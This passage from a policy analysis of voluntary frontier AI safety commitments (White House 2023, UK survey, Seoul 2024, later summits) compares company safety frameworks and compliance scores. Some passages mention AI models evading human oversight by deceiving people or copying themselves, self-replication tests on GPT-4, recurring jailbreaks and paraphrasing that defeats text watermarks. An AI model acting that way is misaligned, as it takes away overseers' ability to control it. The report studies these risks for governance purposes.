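The weak status also had advantages. The White House needed a text that seven companies would sign, whereas the UK government could list practices that none of them had agreed to, such as justifying a training run to the authorities before it began. This probably helps explain why the UK list is much longer and more demanding. Requiring practices that nobody had tried on a large scale might also have forced companies to spend money on measures that turned out to be useless. Some practices also do not fit every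 company. Most of the advice on misuse applies to models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can filter requests and ban users. A company that publishes its model's weights can do little of this.

The government meant the survey to help both the companies and people reading their policies. A journalist or researcher could compare a company's policy against the survey's 42 categories to see what it had left out, and researchers at Cambridge later scored the companies' answers this way.

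Ministers were inconsistent about how settled the practices were. In the press release of 27 October, the government said it was publishing "emerging processes" because safety best practices "have not yet been established for frontier AI development". Thirteen days later, in the parliamentary statement, ministers said that the UK had published the survey to share "best practice" on developing AI safely. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues also called the section on capability scaling a list of "best practices" in *Responsible Scaling*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Later descriptions of the survey therefore give some support to the idea that the UK government regarded frontier AI safety as a matter of adopting known practices, but the survey itself gives very little.

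### What the government admitted nobody could do

The government acknowledged that many of the practices might not work. In its most important caveat, about evaluation, it wrote that accepted methods did not yet exist for testing many relevant properties of models, and that it was unclear how reliable current methods were or how well they predicted a model's later behaviour.

The UK government preferred the word *controllability* to *alignment*, and asked companies to test for "propensities" to use capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. But its example, a model's capability to copy itself to other computers, was an ability rather than a propensity. The government probably had no better example, because propensities are much harder to test than abilities.

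The advice on flaws reported by outsiders has a similar weakness. A company can usually find and repair the faulty code behind an ordinary software bug, but it may not know how to fix a model that can be jailbroken, and users had repeatedly found new jailbreaks after developers blocked the old ones. The government therefore thought that bug bounties would not transfer straightforwardly to AI models, and that publicising a flaw might be wrong if it would take a very long time to fix. The White House had asked for such bounties three months earlier without mentioning this difficulty.

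The government's advice on watermarks covered text, which the White House's had not, and described one way to watermark it. The developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Suppose half the words in ordinary writing belong to a favoured set and the model raises the share to 60%. A ten-word sentence would then have six favoured words instead of five, which could easily be chance. A thousand-word passage would have about 600 instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance, so a detector with a list of the favoured words can recognise the text. But if someone uses a second model to paraphrase the passage, many of the words change and the share falls back towards half.

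Watermarks on other kinds of content have limits as well. The government wrote that any identifier could be circumvented and that none was certain to work on a large scale. It still thought using several together was worthwhile, because they would make deception harder and catch people who didn't try to hide what they were doing. This is a reasonable argument for using them, as long as nobody takes the absence of a watermark as proof that a picture is real.

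The government acknowledged that leaving information out of a training dataset does not always stop a model from discovering it or working it out by reasoning. A company can remove documents about making a particular poison, for example, but the model may work out the method from ordinary chemistry textbooks. The government therefore recommended filtering training data as an additional layer of defence, along with measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

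In the survey's introduction, the government acknowledged that some of the listed practices might "ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable", and that there were valuable measures nobody had considered yet. Adam Leon Smith of the British Computer Society, who praised the survey in the press release, also said it was hard to discuss the safety of systems so advanced that nobody had built them yet.

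The 42 categories alone convey some of this. All three categories on AI-generated material begin with "research" or "explore", which suggests that the techniques are unfinished, and one category under evaluation is to support the science of evaluation. But the categories on risk thresholds and on removing dangerous data contain no hint that the tests may miss something. The table above has the same fault. The warnings are easy to find in the full text but are lost when someone reduces it to a checklist, the form that busy officials and executives are most likely to use.

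The list also contains very little about how to make a model controllable. Alignment is one of ten research topics in a single category, and most of the other practices are ways to detect danger, limit access to a model or respond after something has gone wrong. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found most of the government's requests fine but thought company policies did not address some key priorities at all.

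### How the companies answered

Anthropic and Meta gave very different answers on responsible capability scaling. Anthropic had already published a Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. This is a *safety framework*, a document in which a company sets out its risk thresholds, tests and mitigations. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* committed the company to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever the models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures.

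Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms:

- ASL-1 is for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
- ASL-2 is for models with early signs of danger. They might give instructions for a biological weapon, for instance, but the instructions are unreliable or no better than what a search engine can find. Anthropic placed its own model Claude here.
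- ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that can act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet, because Anthropic considered them too far from existing systems.

Each level requires stricter safety and security than the one below. Anthropic argued that this gives a company a good reason to solve safety problems, because solving them allows it to train the next model. It hoped that other developers would adopt the same standard and compete to meet it.

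This answer has most parts of the government's procedure, including thresholds, mitigations and a commitment to pause. Its main weakness is that it is vague about when a model moves up a level. Two observers could easily disagree about whether a model "substantially" raises a risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance, lists verifiable thresholds among its top recommendations for Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic had also not defined ASL-4, which was a significant gap because it expected the most serious dangers at that level and beyond.

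Under the same heading, Meta (2023) described its record in general terms. It mentioned a decade of work by its research laboratory, its continued investment in a Responsible AI team and the care it had taken with its Llama models. It noted that it had signed the White House commitments, which it said reflected things it had been "building into our products for years", and it looked forward to further discussion at the summit. In this part of its answer, Meta gave no threshold, no mitigation tied to a threshold and no circumstance in which it would pause.

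Meta was more concrete about red-teaming. It said that employees, contractors and outside firms had red-teamed Llama 2, and that more than 2,500 hackers had tested models from Meta and other companies at the DEF CON convention in August. But its entry on monitoring for misuse only refers readers to its previous answer, which is about reporting flaws. This is partly because Meta published Llama 2's weights, and a developer cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers. Meta argued that open release compensates for this by letting thousands of outside contributors find risks and help fix them. The UK government accepted that open models can help safety research, but warned that users may remove the safeguards.

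The gap between the two answers is unsurprising, because the government had only asked companies to describe their policies and had set no minimum standard. Meta did what was asked by describing its approach. Publishing the answers under common headings was still useful, because anyone could compare Meta's answer with Anthropic's and see that Meta's had no thresholds.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI fell in between, with frameworks planned but not finished. Google DeepMind already had a committee of senior leaders, the Responsibility and Safety Council, that advised on whether to continue developing or release a model (Google DeepMind, 2023). For future models, it was exploring a scheme of risk categories. It would assign a model to a category before training, based on how similar models had turned out, and apply the mitigations for that category. Only a committee of experts could relax those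 mitigations. Google DeepMind wrote that designing such a scheme presented "significant, open scientific challenges", which is close to the UK government's own view.

OpenAI (2023) said it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it larger. In the meantime, it had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability level, but did not decide whether to train them. The framework appeared in December. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. It would release a model only if the scores were medium or lower, and would stop developing one if it could not bring a risk below critical.

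The companies' answers on testing varied just as much. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that it had dealt with the findings, which it called "marginal". It did not explain how it had run the tests, so readers have to take this on trust. OpenAI gave more detail. It wrote that its red-teamers had put the same questions about such weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research without a loss of accuracy, so the risk was not zero, but OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough for someone to obtain a weapon.

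Even OpenAI's answer was less cautious than its earlier publications in one respect. OpenAI reported that ARC had concluded from preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to copy itself, but left out the warning in its system card that these tests could not show whether the released model could do so.

However, OpenAI was franker than the UK government about alignment. It wrote that its existing techniques "will not work for superintelligence", because they rely on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It had set up a team aiming to solve the problem within four years, and planned to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. OpenAI did not claim to have a method that other companies could adopt.

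Capability scaling policies later became much more common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Meta has since revised its policy, and the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines the thresholds that were missing from Meta's October 2023 answer.

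## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds in advance, as the UK government had suggested seven months earlier. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

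### Who signed

Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nine of the 16 had signed the White House commitments in 2023, but Elon Musk's xAI had not.

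UK ministers claimed in the press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the 16 represented the most significant AI companies in the world. This was somewhat exaggerated, since China's largest technology companies, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, were not among them. Still, the White House list had included no Chinese companies.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added more organisations to its online list, as the update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. MLex (2025) named them as the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. That made 20 signatories, of which 12 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR.

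### The sentence on best practices

Most of the text consists of eight new commitments, numbered I to VIII. In a sentence before them, the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices" for frontier AI safety. The sentence lists the eight White House items from July 2023 in the same order and in nearly the same words. For example, both texts commit companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

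The Seoul commitments kept the White House headings but left out the paragraphs under them, which had contained most of the substance. In July 2023, companies had promised to give significant attention to five risk areas when red-teaming, but in Seoul they promised to red-team for "severe and novel threats". The White House heading on information sharing had covered sharing among companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In Seoul, the companies promised only "to work toward information sharing", so a company could meet the commitment by discussing any topic with one competitor.

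The table compares the three documents.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | UK survey, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By staff and outside experts, in five risk areas | More detail on timing and outsiders' access | By staff and outsiders, with no list of risk areas |
| Information sharing | Join a forum to develop shared standards | Report to government before and during training and at release | Heading shortened; commitment VII adds sharing with home governments |
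| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | Eight categories of security practice | White House heading kept word for word |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | A channel for reports, with doubts about bounties | Incentives, with no examples |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or provenance data for sound and images | Research on watermarks, including for text | Sound and images only, with no mention of watermarks |
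| Public reports | For each significant new model, including effects on bias | Merged with information sharing | Kept, without bias |
| Research on societal risks | Bias, discrimination and privacy | Ten research topics, including alignment | Kept, without examples |
| Society's greatest challenges | Climate, cancer and cyber threats | Dropped | Restored, without examples |
| Risk thresholds | None | Suggested | Promised |
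| Monitoring for misuse | None | Added | Dropped as a named practice |
| Control of training data | None | Added | Dropped |
| Outside checks on compliance | None | Suggested, for example through audits | Companies explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part |

Of the three areas that the UK government had added in October, only capability scaling became a promise in Seoul. Companies can still monitor misuse or filter their training data as mitigations, but they did not promise to do either. Several of the companies that signed publish their models' weights, and they could hardly have promised to monitor misuse.

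The phrase "current best practices" is the strongest evidence in the three documents that governments treated safety as a matter of adopting known methods. In July 2023, the White House and the companies had called red-teaming part of an open area of scientific inquiry, and in October the UK government had said that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist. The Seoul commitments listed red-teaming as a best practice in May 2024 without repeating either warning. The drafters may have meant only that the listed practices were the best available, even if unreliable. But a company that read only the sentence listing them would not learn that a red team could miss a dangerous capability.

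The Seoul commitments also changed which models are covered. They defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", almost the same definition as in the UK survey. This includes a new model that only equals the world's best, which the White House wording of July 2023 might not have covered. It excludes a model that is the best its maker has built but falls short of the world's best. The September 2023 signatories had accepted duties for such models, so a company behind the frontier promised less under the Seoul commitments than under the White House ones.

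### Commitments I to VIII

The numbered commitments fall under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover managing risk, VI covers responsibility inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency to outsiders.

Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work. It should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside tests, including any by the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

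Under Commitment II, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close the model is to doing so. It also has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model.

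In October 2023, the UK government wanted thresholds that different observers would judge alike. The Seoul requirement is looser: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The UK government also wanted companies to inform the authorities whenever a model reached a threshold. The Seoul text doesn't include this duty, but companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, when they define thresholds.

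Commitment III is to explain how the company will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. These mitigations might include changing how the model behaves or tightening security around unreleased weights.

Under commitment IV, each company sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it assesses that mitigations would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigations can do this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No earlier government list contained a promise this strong. The White House commitments never required a company to withhold a model, and the UK survey's advice on pausing had no signatories.

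The promise is harder to keep for development than for release, because a company learns most about a model by testing it after training, when the model already exists. To stop earlier, the company would need forecasts and tests during training, which commitment I requires only "as appropriate". A company that tests only finished models can refuse to release a dangerous one or train it further, but someone could still steal the weights.

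In commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four, including finding risks, defining thresholds and checking whether mitigations work. Here the text does acknowledge a knowledge gap, since companies would have little need to promise this if they could already do all of it well. In commitment VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep reviewing their internal governance.

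Under Commitment VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the preceding commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company weighs its own commercial interest against the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to this exception as a limit on the promise. Companies should still give the withheld details to trusted actors, such as their home governments.

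Finally, under commitment VIII, a company explains "how, if at all" outsiders help assess its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and whether it follows that framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### One model, from assessment to decision

Consider a company whose new model is unusually good at biology. The Seoul text contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented.

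1. The company chooses which risks to assess. It picks biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves out the manipulation of users because it thinks the danger is remote. The text refers to "severe risks" without listing them, so the choice is the company's.
2. It sets a threshold. It decides that a model would be intolerable if it gave people without laboratory training expert help in making a known pathogen. To measure this, it writes 100 questions about laboratory problems. Specialists get 50 right, and the company sets the threshold at 60. It asks its home government for advice but does not have to take it.
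3. It tests the model. After two days the model scores 54, which is below the threshold. Testers then spend two more weeks on better prompts and tools, and the score rises to 66. The company decided how long to continue, and if it had stopped after two days it could have released the model without further safeguards.
4. It chooses mitigations. It trains the model to refuse such questions and adds a filter, and the score drops to 8.
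5. It judges the remaining risk. A red team gets past the filter on some questions and raises the score to 35. The company concludes that 35 is safely below 60, although a patient criminal might do better than the red team.
6. It decides whether to release the model, and does so. If the red team had reached 63, the company would have had to keep the model back while it improved the filter. It would have had to give up on the model only after concluding that no mitigation could work, and it decides when to stop trying.
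7. It decides what to publish. It reports that the model passed, but withholds the questions and the scores because they might help someone build a weapon.

Two companies could make all seven judgements about the same model in good faith and reach different results, and both would have kept the Seoul commitments. A company that set the threshold at 80 could have released the model with no filter, because even at 66 the model would not have reached the threshold. If the threshold were 30, the existing filter would not have been enough to allow release.

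### Letting companies write the procedure

The White House named practices for companies to adopt, while in Seoul the companies promised to design their own procedure, publish it and follow it. An outsider can easily check whether a company has a bug bounty, but checking commitment IV requires reading the company's framework and finding out whether the company followed it. This gives companies an incentive to set vague thresholds, because critics can more easily catch a company breaking precise, strict ones.

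The governments had good reasons not to write a particular test and score into the Seoul text. In October 2023, the UK government had admitted that many relevant properties of models had no accepted test. Any method the governments chose might soon have proved useless, and they would then have had to persuade 16 companies in six countries to replace it. The companies therefore reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future" given "the evolving state of the science in this area". A company that changes its approach has to disclose the change publicly and give its reasons. In the press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto also welcomed the flexibility.

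A sensible threshold also depends on how a company releases its models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count a filter as protection. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute publish models for others to download, so they should set their thresholds for what a model can do without its safeguards. A single rule for both kinds of company would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

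Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the commitments would also speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Researchers would at least be able to compare sixteen published frameworks.

The main objection is that a company can choose a threshold that none of its models will ever meet, or change the threshold later. The clause that lets companies change their approaches as the science evolves covers those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. The clause could be read as letting a company change only how it keeps that promise, but a looser reading lets it weaken the promise itself, so long as it announces the change and gives reasons. A company whose new model scores 66 against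 a threshold of 60 has an obvious motive to decide that the threshold was too cautious, and having to disclose the change would be embarrassing but would not prevent it.

The frameworks that companies later published set thresholds for different risks. In December 2025, METR found that Google DeepMind's thresholds covered harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons and cyberattacks, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A model with an exceptional ability to manipulate people could therefore have crossed a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at Meta.

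The baselines differed too. OpenAI used a fixed baseline, measuring how much a model helped a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Under Meta's test, a model could stay below the threshold because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one, so each company's release could make the next easier to justify.

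The companies had agreed that each would set its own thresholds, but several people who welcomed the commitments wanted shared ones. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said it was vital to reach international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that they would protect others as well as the company that set them. Yoshua Bengio said the promises would "obviously" have to be accompanied by regulation.

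There was also some reason to doubt that companies would keep their promises. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the UK government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this record, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

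The uncertainty of the science is a good reason to let companies revise their tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. Technical expertise can't settle whether a one in a thousand chance of a serious attack is tolerable, and most of the people who would suffer from the attack have no say in the company's decision. A company also earns money from releasing a model and bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Governments are better placed to decide how much danger is acceptable, and the day after the companies signed, governments promised to start doing so.

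### The governments' own promise

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without mitigations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the statement's full text.

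The ministers named two capabilities that could pose such risks. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers included a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability. They did not specify how much help with a weapon would count as meaningful, or which test would show it.

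Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would together set thresholds "where risks become severe". Commitment II would have linked the two, because it says a company's thresholds should align with international agreements that its home government has joined. If governments had agreed, say, that no model should help a novice complete more than a certain share of the steps towards a known weapon, signatories from those countries would have had to take that limit into account. A company could still have chosen a stricter limit, but a laxer one would have been hard to defend.

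The governments promised less than the announcement suggested. The UK government's press release said that countries were agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds", but in the statement ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also acknowledged that the science of AI safety needed to advance and that some risks needed more data. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments, as MiniMax and 01.ai did later.

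Before the Paris summit, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations urged governments to act on the Seoul statement. Its *CFG policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* proposed that they jointly take the first steps towards standardised international thresholds, but governments did not do so. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* described its purpose as a shift from safety to the adoption of AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* was harsher, describing discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul to produce for the summit, but did so away from the main venue.

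The Paris summit produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI instead of shared thresholds. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The UK had organised the first summit and co-hosted the second, and most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were American.

The subject had faded further by February 2026, when India hosted the next summit in New Delhi. The United States, China, 84 other countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Companies separately signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*,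 reported that the companies made two promises, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected.

Both are useful, and better testing in other languages may improve safety somewhat. But neither addresses the severe risks that the companies had promised in Seoul to manage, or limits what a company may release. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the New Delhi commitments did not openly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that these had not reached the official outcome.

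The hosts' loss of interest is only part of the explanation. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation's message on AI policy, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Shared thresholds would be of little use without the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that other governments have little leverage to get anyone to negotiate, because companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

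## How far companies did what the lists asked, 2023 to 2026

None of the three lists came with a body to monitor the companies, so outside researchers and journalists did most of the checking. Because they could not inspect the companies' internal records, they mostly scored what the companies had published.

Three groups of researchers each scored companies against one of the lists. In autumn 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers to the UK government with the 42 practices in its survey, in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on evidence published up to the end of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety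 Frameworks* (2025). Six companies appear in all three studies.

| Company | UK survey, 2023 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Seoul frameworks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% |

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a much harder test than the other two, so the low marks in the last column do not mean that the companies got worse. The order of the companies is more informative than the percentages, but it also depends on what the researchers counted.

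### Six companies against the UK survey

Fifteen people took part in the UK exercise, including AI safety researchers, forecasters and experts on regulation. For each of the 42 practices, they gave a company 2 points if its published policy met the practice, 1 if it might have and 0 if it did not. At least two people checked each score. Out of a possible 84 points, Anthropic got about 69 and Meta about 40. The reviewers also gave letter grades: a B for Anthropic, a C for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, an E for Amazon and an F for Meta.

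Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling because it was the only company that had already published a policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost marks because they were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft lost marks because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Meta did badly on protecting model weights and monitoring misuse, largely because it publishes its weights. Amazon gave a short answer that was strong on the physical security of its data centres, but it did not commit to third-party audits.

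None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought this might mean the government had worded that practice too broadly.

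Some marks depended on how a company understood the question. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about its users' data and so did not describe how it handled training data, where it may have had good controls. The companies also wrote their answers before the government published the 42 practices, so a company may have left out a practice because it did not follow it or only because nobody had asked about it.

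The scoring system has two further weaknesses. A "maybe" earns half credit, so a company whose answers were too vague for the reviewers to judge on any of the 42 practices would get 50%, slightly more than Meta. Every practice also counts equally, so a company that met none of the seven practices on capability scaling, which include setting risk thresholds and having a plan to pause, would get 83% if it met the other 35, slightly more than Anthropic.

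Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, published the full spreadsheet and invited readers to try different scores. They called the 42 practices "best practice", although the government had said best practices did not yet exist. Their scores are best read as measuring how closely each company's answer matched the government's list.

### The White House commitments one year on

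In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All except Inflection replied, and she also asked outside researchers for comment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting.

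The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a summary of the article, described this as welcome progress "with big caveats". One caveat was that nobody could tell what the commitments themselves had changed. Transformer's separate check, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called the companies' adherence "patchy". Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, told MIT Technology Review that companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI. According to Hindi's *Hickok* (2024), she wanted the United States to regulate them.

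Companies' replies to journalists show what they claim to have done but are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues assessed the 16 companies more systematically by applying the same 30 yes-or-no questions to each. They searched each company's own documents, partly with an AI search service, and did not use leaks or press reports. They gave a mark only when they found enough evidence.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole group discussed the cases where they disagreed. Two people scoring by coin toss would have agreed about 50% of the time, so the scores still depended considerably on judgement. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

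Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 marks out of 30. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 marks, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the risk areas |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum |
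| Model weights | 17% | Eleven companies got no marks |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies got no marks |
| AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies got full marks automatically |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the mark for empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the mark for helping citizens understand AI |

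Companies did well where a promise was easy or good for business. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also advertised the models. All 16 had also joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by NIST, which earned them the mark for joining a forum. But Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information about risks there, so they gave only seven companies the mark for belonging to a forum that did, mostly because those companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the mark for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

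The low score for outside reports of flaws is more surprising. Half the companies had no public programme that clearly covered their AI systems. A company with a bug bounty has every reason to advertise it, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. A zero on this commitment, unlike on most of the others, therefore probably means that the company had not done what it promised.

### Automatic marks and missing evidence

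The 92% for AI-generated content is somewhat misleading. The commitment covers only sound and images, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave full marks to the eight of the 16 companies whose flagship models produced neither. Anthropic, for example, got all four marks although it had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did produce sound or images averaged about 84%, still the highest result for any commitment. Six of them sat on the steering committee of an industry group that develops a standard for recording where content came from. Apple, which also produced such content, got no marks.

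The automatic marks also raised some companies' totals. Salesforce scored 15 out of 30 (50%), but would have scored 11 out of 26 (42%) without the four questions that did not apply to it. Anthropic would have dropped only from 80% to 77%.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment on model weights, 17% and 22.9%, and both also appear in the peer-reviewed version of their paper. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the lower average but full marks in the higher one because it apparently does not develop frontier models. The lower average is the better one to use because it fits their statements that eleven companies, including Palantir, got no marks and that no company got more than two out of three.

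The eleven companies may have guarded their weights despite the 17% figure. They had promised to protect the weights but not to explain how, and a detailed explanation might help a thief. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reports required a company to publish anything about its conduct. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each of their three questions about weights, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

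Wang and colleagues marked strictly in some places and generously in others. Salesforce got no mark for its 19 internal red-teaming exercises because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Scale AI got no mark for red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4 because the question was about Scale AI's own models. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the mark for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

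A company could also score zero without breaking a promise. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, but the July 2023 signatories had made their most specific promises only about models more powerful than the industry frontier. A weaker company's flagship might never have met that condition.

The seven July signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months probably explain little of the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before evidence collection ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be unsurprising, because the White House had written the list with those seven companies. Inflection was an exception in the July group, scoring only 37%.

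### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main promise in Seoul is easier to check, because its simplest part was to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so: ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later. Stelling and colleagues still counted twelve in a version of their paper that they revised after February 2026. They name six companies that had not published one: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung Electronics are also missing from METR's list. A year after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published a framework.

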